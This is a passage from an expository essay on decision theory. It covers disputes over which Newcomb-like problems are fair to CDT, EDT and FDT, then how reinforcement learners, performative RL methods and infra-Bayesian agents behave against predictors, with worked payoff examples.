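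Nobody concludes from this that Bad Decision Theory is as good as the others, because in life such descriptions are true more often than they are reversed. The reply similarly argues that anyone who runs into a no-free-lunch theorem needs a prior. But it bases its prior for Revenge and Apology on symmetry, and in the example a symmetrical weighting makes every theory tie. If experience is a reason to give true descriptions more weight than reversed ones, it could also be a reason to give Revenge more weight than Apology, or less.

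### A definition that excludes Newcomb's problem

A causal theorist can accept that the outcome of a fair problem depends only on the agent's behaviour and still deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because its outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which are entirely outside the agent's control. Schwarz made this point when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. By this standard, only action-determined problems are fair.

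A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* goes further, arguing that the predictor specifically punishes people who choose by causal expected utility. It doesn't, because someone who takes both boxes out of habit will also find box B empty. But the causal theorist doesn't need this stronger claim, since she can object to any payoff that depends on a forecast, whoever it hurts.

Schwarz also notes that "depends" could mean evidential dependence, and that EDT will often beat FDT if it does. Against the predictor who checks only for an undetectable gene, for example, EDT recommends one-boxing and FDT does not. Each of the three theories therefore has a matching definition:

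| What the payoff may depend on | Is Newcomb's problem fair? | Theory it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Acts already performed | No | CDT |
| The choice, wherever something computes it | Yes, if the predictor models her reasoning | FDT |
| Anything for which the choice is evidence | Yes | EDT, in many problems |

Schwarz could find no independent criterion by which FDT always does best in fair problems, and the only reading he found that helps FDT seemed to him tailored to it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill also objects that nobody has defined the class of fair problems or explained why doing best in it matters.

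Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, without appealing to fairness, that it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from people we love for fear that they would adopt the correct theory and do worse. MacAskill answers that the theory he would want his child to follow depends on what he knows. If a long-dead predictor had filled the boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he had seen inside and she hadn't, he would hope she followed CDT. So asking what we would want for someone else raises the same dispute about whose evidence to use.

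Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, proposes a more exact standard. Anyone who states a decision problem should also specify how agents come to face it. We can then score each policy by its expected payoff over that whole process, using the problem's own prior probabilities. In Bomb, the process includes the cases in which the predictor leaves the left box empty. In Revenge, it includes the simulation, so the best policy is to take both boxes there as well. The standard is clear, at least for problems with a single agent, and it doesn't depend on intuitions about fairness. But updateless theories choose policies by this score, so they naturally do well by it. A causal theorist who wants to know what to do once the boxes are full will not accept it as the test.

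A definition of fairness could avoid the disputed word "depends" by requiring only that people who make the same choice get the same payoff, whatever theory they follow. This excludes games that pay people for their theory, and it counts Newcomb's problem as fair if the predictor is perfect. But causal theorists would still object that one-boxers and two-boxers were offered boxes with different contents, so this definition isn't neutral between the two camps either.

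### Whether Skalse's game is fair

The causal theorist can't make that objection to Skalse's game. Every player finds the same boxes, filled according to what one chosen theory permits. A player's payoff depends only on which box she takes, so the game is action-determined and therefore decision-determined. It also satisfies the rules against deceiving players and against paying them according to their theory.

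When the host builds the game against FDT, the game meets even the requirement of accurate beliefs. An FDT agent can know that the opaque box holds $2,000 and still take the $1,000. The ideal agent, who picks the option with the highest payoff, would take the $2,000. So FDT doesn't always choose as the ideal agent would, and it loses to CDT in a problem that seems to fit Yudkowsky and Soares's definition as worded.

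By the same requirement, the game built against CDT isn't a fair test for a CDT follower. CDT's advice changes once she works out what the opaque box contains, so she can't follow it while holding accurate beliefs about both the box and her theory. If she can't work out what CDT permits, she can lose to other players even though the game is action-determined. The claim that CDT is unbeatable in action-determined problems therefore holds only when its followers can know what each act would bring them.

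Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the difficulty in a footnote. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of an FDT agent does. Followers of FDT always lose this game, while those of CDT and EDT might win. They consider the game intuitively unfair to FDT, and suggest comparing FDT's result with CDT's result in an analogous game that uses a copy of a CDT agent. They admit that they don't know how to find the right analogue in general, or whether one always exists.

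Skalse's game can be changed in a similar way, so that the host fills the opaque box according to each player's own theory. Followers of FDT still get $1,000, but followers of other theories can no longer get more, because the opaque box is empty for anyone whose theory permits taking it. The same change to drnickbone's game against TDT gives followers of TDT $1,000,000 and followers of CDT $1,000. But a predictor that simulates each player's own theory is very close to the one in Newcomb's problem, and it again gives different boxes to people who follow different theories. A causal theorist who rejects the comparison in Newcomb's problem has the same reason to reject it here.

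## Learning agents that play repeatedly against a predictor

Every theory compared so far starts from a description of the game. An agent that plays the same game many times can instead choose based on what its past choices earned. If one learning rule earned as much as possible both against predictors and in ordinary problems, an agent could follow it without first deciding which theory is right.

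The usual method is reinforcement learning. A value-based learner estimates the reward from each act in each situation. After every round, it moves its estimate for the act it chose a fraction of the way towards the reward it received. With an estimate of 5, a reward of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 5.5. The learner mostly picks the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another in case its estimates are wrong. An *ε-greedy* learner does this with a small probability ε. A *softmax* learner is more likely to choose acts with higher estimates, and favours the act with the highest estimate more strongly over time. In ordinary problems, such learners find the best policy if they explore enough and adjust their estimates at a suitable rate.

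Repetition changes Newcomb's problem. Neal thinks a valid version probably allows each participant only one episode, and notes that Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 but found it contrary to the spirit of the problem. If the predictor bases its predictions on past choices, even a causal reasoner may take one box now to make the predictor more likely to fill it in later rounds. In the games below, the predictor examines the agent's current policy instead, so past choices matter only through what the agent has learned from them.

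### A predictor that reads the odds

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. In one example, a self-driving car chooses between careful and aggressive driving. If it chose at random each day, and other drivers didn't know which to expect, careful driving might do better. But once drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut these cars off, which reduces the advantage.

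In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the learner's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing yields 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing yields 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty. One-boxing averages 10p, two-boxing averages 5 + 10p, and the policy as a whole averages 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing averages | Two-boxing averages | The policy averages |
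|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |

Suppose a learner starts by one-boxing 99% of the time. In the few rounds when it takes both boxes, it earns about 5 more, so it begins to two-box more often. The box is then full less often, and the learner's estimates of what each choice earns both fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays 5 higher. The learner ends up earning about half what it earned at the start, although its estimates become accurate once its policy settles.

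The result is different if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem. With 90% accuracy and the same prizes, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing averages 6, so the learner comes to one-box, as EDT recommends. The learner uses the same rule to update its estimates against the predictor that reads its odds, but it follows CDT's advice there because its chance of a full box is the same whichever act it happens to draw.

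### What a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, in which every act the learner still takes is among the best available given that policy. The theorem requires that the learner eventually almost always picks an act with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. The result follows because, if some other act were better under the final policy, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and its policy would change.

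In an ordinary problem, rewards don't depend on the policy, so this condition leads the learner to the best acts. With a predictor, the ratifiable policy can be far worse than the best one. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the learner takes act 1 with probability p. It loses 100 × (p − 0.5)² every round and gains an extra 1 when it takes act 1. The best policy takes act 1 with probability 0.505 and averages about 0.50. But act 1 is better by 1 under any policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take it, which averages −24.

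A game can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the learner plays against an opponent who draws from the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, with average payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3. A learner that settles on always choosing B therefore earns half of what it could.

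A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies, because it may never discover that an act it has given up is better. It could then keep one-boxing and collect 10 every round. But stopping exploration could also leave it with a poor option in an ordinary problem, where it would have found a better one by exploring.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards, and the way one situation leads to another, vary continuously with the policy. With a single situation and two acts, if neither act is ratifiable as a constant policy, then each act looks better to someone who always takes the other. Because the rewards vary continuously, the two acts look equally good under some mixture of them, and that mixture is ratifiable. For larger problems, the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a more general result of the same kind.

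Continuity is a reasonable assumption for a predictor that estimates the learner's odds by sampling its choices. Without it, there may be no odds for the learner to settle on. For example, suppose Death goes to Damascus if the man is at least 50% likely to be there, and to Aleppo otherwise. Whatever odds the man chooses, he might visit the city where Death is waiting, and he would do better to go to the other one.

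### Learners that never settle

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may not reach it. Suppose the man gets 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as he does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and averages 5. An ε-greedy learner can't follow it, because it always favours one city. If it picks the other city 1% of the time, it averages about 0.2. Its estimate for the favoured city falls until it switches to the other, where Death soon follows. It might eventually visit both cities equally often, but Death could still predict nearly every visit.

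A softmax learner can mix evenly, but that doesn't help in the Repellor Problem, a three-act game that Bell and colleagues constructed. The only ratifiable policy takes each act a third of the time. Close to that policy, an act's reward rises as the learner takes it more often, so a slight preference for one act reinforces itself. Farther away, each act is rewarded according to how often the learner takes the next act in a fixed cycle. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose preference for the best act keeps sharpening almost surely never converges in this game if it explores indefinitely and uses the same learning rate for every act.

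In Bell and colleagues' 2021 experiments, softmax learners played a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo pays 5. They reliably found the best policy, which chooses Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided they sharpened their preferences slowly enough. In rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 10 for losing and a reward of 1 for winning, against an opponent who copied the learner's odds, neither softmax nor ε-greedy learners seemed to settle on a policy. The ε-greedy learners kept switching between acts in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that convergence is impossible in this game.

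Research on *performative reinforcement learning* studies the same difficulty under another name. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the environment it brings about, which is close to being ratifiable. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the continuity assumption and lets the learner draw a policy at random for each episode. The environment responds to the policy drawn, and the learner compares its average reward with what one fixed alternative would have earned in the same environments.

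This helps against the Death who switches cities at 50%. Suppose the man picks one of two policies with equal probability. Under the first, he goes to Damascus with a 50% chance, and under the second, with a 49% chance. Death waits in Damascus for the first policy and in Aleppo for the second, so the man averages 5 and 4.9 respectively, or 4.95 overall. Any fixed policy would average 5 in those same two environments, which is only 0.05 more, and the gap shrinks as the second policy gets closer to 50%.

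When there are many situations, Mandal finds that such mixtures can always achieve a weaker, "local" kind of stability, which measures the benefit of a change in behaviour over the situations the current policy reaches. A change that helps only in situations the learner rarely reaches may therefore look worthless. Mandal gives an example in which a mixture is perfectly stable locally, but every possible mixture does worse than some alternative by at least a fixed amount. Bringing that shortfall close to zero requires limiting how much the policy can change the way one situation leads to another.

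### Learning the value of a whole policy

A stable policy can still be a bad one, as constant two-boxing shows. The learner could instead estimate what each *policy* earns. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb game, it would find that always one-boxing averages 10 and always two-boxing averages 5. They cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. This method also works without a predictor, but it can require much more experience than value-based learning. With ten situations and two acts in each, a value-based learner needs 20 estimates, one for each act in each situation, while a learner that compares policies has 1,024 to consider even if it never randomises.

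*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that compares the total rewards of slightly different policies to find which direction of change would help, without trying every policy. In the Newcomb game, one-boxing 50% of the time averages 7.50 and 51% of the time averages 7.55, so the learner should one-box more often. A value-based learner misses this because it compares acts while holding fixed the policy, and therefore the chance of a full box.

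Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm gets as close as desired to the best policy, but only if the environment responds smoothly and the learner receives a large enough bonus for randomising. The more strongly the environment responds to the policy, the larger the bonus must be. The best policy here is the one that maximises earnings plus the bonus, so it may not earn the most money. If the bonus in the Newcomb game were 5 times the entropy of the policy (the usual measure of randomness, here in natural units), the learner would one-box about 73% of the time and average 8.66 instead of 10. With the same bonus, it would lose just as much in an ordinary problem where one act always paid 10 and the other 5.

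### Planning for the worst case

A Bayesian agent gives each possible environment a probability and averages over them. An *infra-Bayesian* agent may decline to assign probabilities to some environments, and it then judges each policy by how well it does in the worst of those. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent and tested it in Newcomb's problem and in games without a predictor.

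Their predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing. If its accuracy is α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this equals p, and at α = 0.5 it is one half whatever the agent does. The payoffs are:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Always one-boxing averages 10α, and always two-boxing averages 10 × (1 − α) + 1. One-boxing is better when α is above 0.55, the same threshold Lewis's formula gives when the small prize is a tenth of the large one. At 0.55, every policy averages 5.5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent two-boxed below the threshold and one-boxed above it, earning close to the best possible average each time.

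But the agent didn't learn any of this from the episodes. Aryal and colleagues gave it the reward table, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting forecasts to policies, and they acknowledge that "there is nothing to be learned". Worst-case planning made no difference either, because with only one environment to consider, the worst case is the same as the average. The agent succeeded because it compared whole policies and took into account the predictor's response to each. A Bayesian agent that did the same with the same information would also have one-boxed.

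The experiments without a predictor test the worst-case rule itself. In the simplest, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, each with a fixed but unknown chance of paying 1. When Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian agent the same probabilities over environments as a Bayesian agent, the two made identical choices, so the infra-Bayesian method did not reduce performance when the agent had no unquantified uncertainty.

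In the next game, the first arm's chance of giving a reward can be anything from 30% to 70% and the second's anything from 40% to 80%, and both can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm kept giving rewards more often, and could lose up to 0.3 a round as a result. Bayesian agents certain that the first arm was better could lose up to 0.5. However, Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent who initially considered all the permitted chances equally likely would also choose the second arm.

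In the third game, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in a risky world the arm that does so more often sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The agent doesn't know which arm is which or whether the world is risky. *Regret* is how much less reward it gets than someone who knows both and chooses perfectly. The table gives the median total regret. The Bayesian agents in it always choose the arm with the highest expected value.

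| | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian with accurate odds of risk | Bayesian who thinks risk is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of worlds are risky | 9.60 | 9.60 | 609.60 |
| 1% of worlds are risky | 39.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster of badly underestimating the risk. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 99 times that of a Bayesian agent with accurate odds, because it keeps avoiding an arm that is usually harmless. Planning for the worst case can therefore make an agent perform much worse in ordinary problems, depending on which environments it does not treat as unlikely.

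### Guarantees for some predictor games

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes how an infra-Bayesian agent could handle repeated games against a predictor. The agent doesn't know which policy the predictor has forecast, and it considers the worst possibility. If the agent acts against the forecast policy, that line of play stops and adds nothing to its expected loss. A one-boxer can therefore ignore the possibility that the predictor forecast two-boxing, because taking one box would contradict that forecast. In the worst remaining case, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,000.

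Under the same model, the best policy is to refuse the termite blackmailer and pay in the counterfactual mugging. One could object that the right answers come from the rule that stops contradictory lines of play, and that someone has to write this rule into the model. On learning, the post claims only that an agent with this model among its hypotheses must converge to one-boxing if it is to achieve low regret. It does not give an algorithm that achieves low regret.

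A theorem in the post identifies games in which good long-run performance in the model carries over to the real game. These games must satisfy a condition called *pseudocausality*, which fails when a worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that an agent following the worse policy never encounters.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes fails this test if a perfect predictor fills box B only for agents who would one-box on seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing box B full always finds it empty. It never faces the choice it would need to make differently, so its experience gives it no reason to change. In the model, an agent that two-boxes when box B is empty can expect $1,000 in the worst case, whatever it would do on seeing the box full. It may therefore keep earning $1,000 a round when it could earn $1,000,000.

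A small change to the rules makes the theorem apply to the game. Suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the box with probability ε for agents who would take both. An agent that one-boxes whenever it sees a full box then contradicts the forecast of two-boxing each time this happens. If that forecast is repeated every round, the chance that the agent never contradicts it is (1 − ε)ⁿ after n rounds. With ε at 1%, this is about 37% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that, over enough rounds, the best policy in the model is to one-box on seeing a full box, though for a single round the model rates both choices equally.

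The theorem also covers transparent boxes when a perfect predictor leaves box B empty only for agents who would two-box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is to one-box if box B is empty and two-box if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. Someone who would two-box on seeing an empty box does see one, so she reaches the situation where her policy makes the wrong choice. In a repeated version of Parfit's Hitchhiker, the theorem's condition holds with the driver who is right 99% of the time, because someone who would refuse to pay still reaches town once in a hundred trips. The condition fails if the driver never errs, because she then never reaches town.
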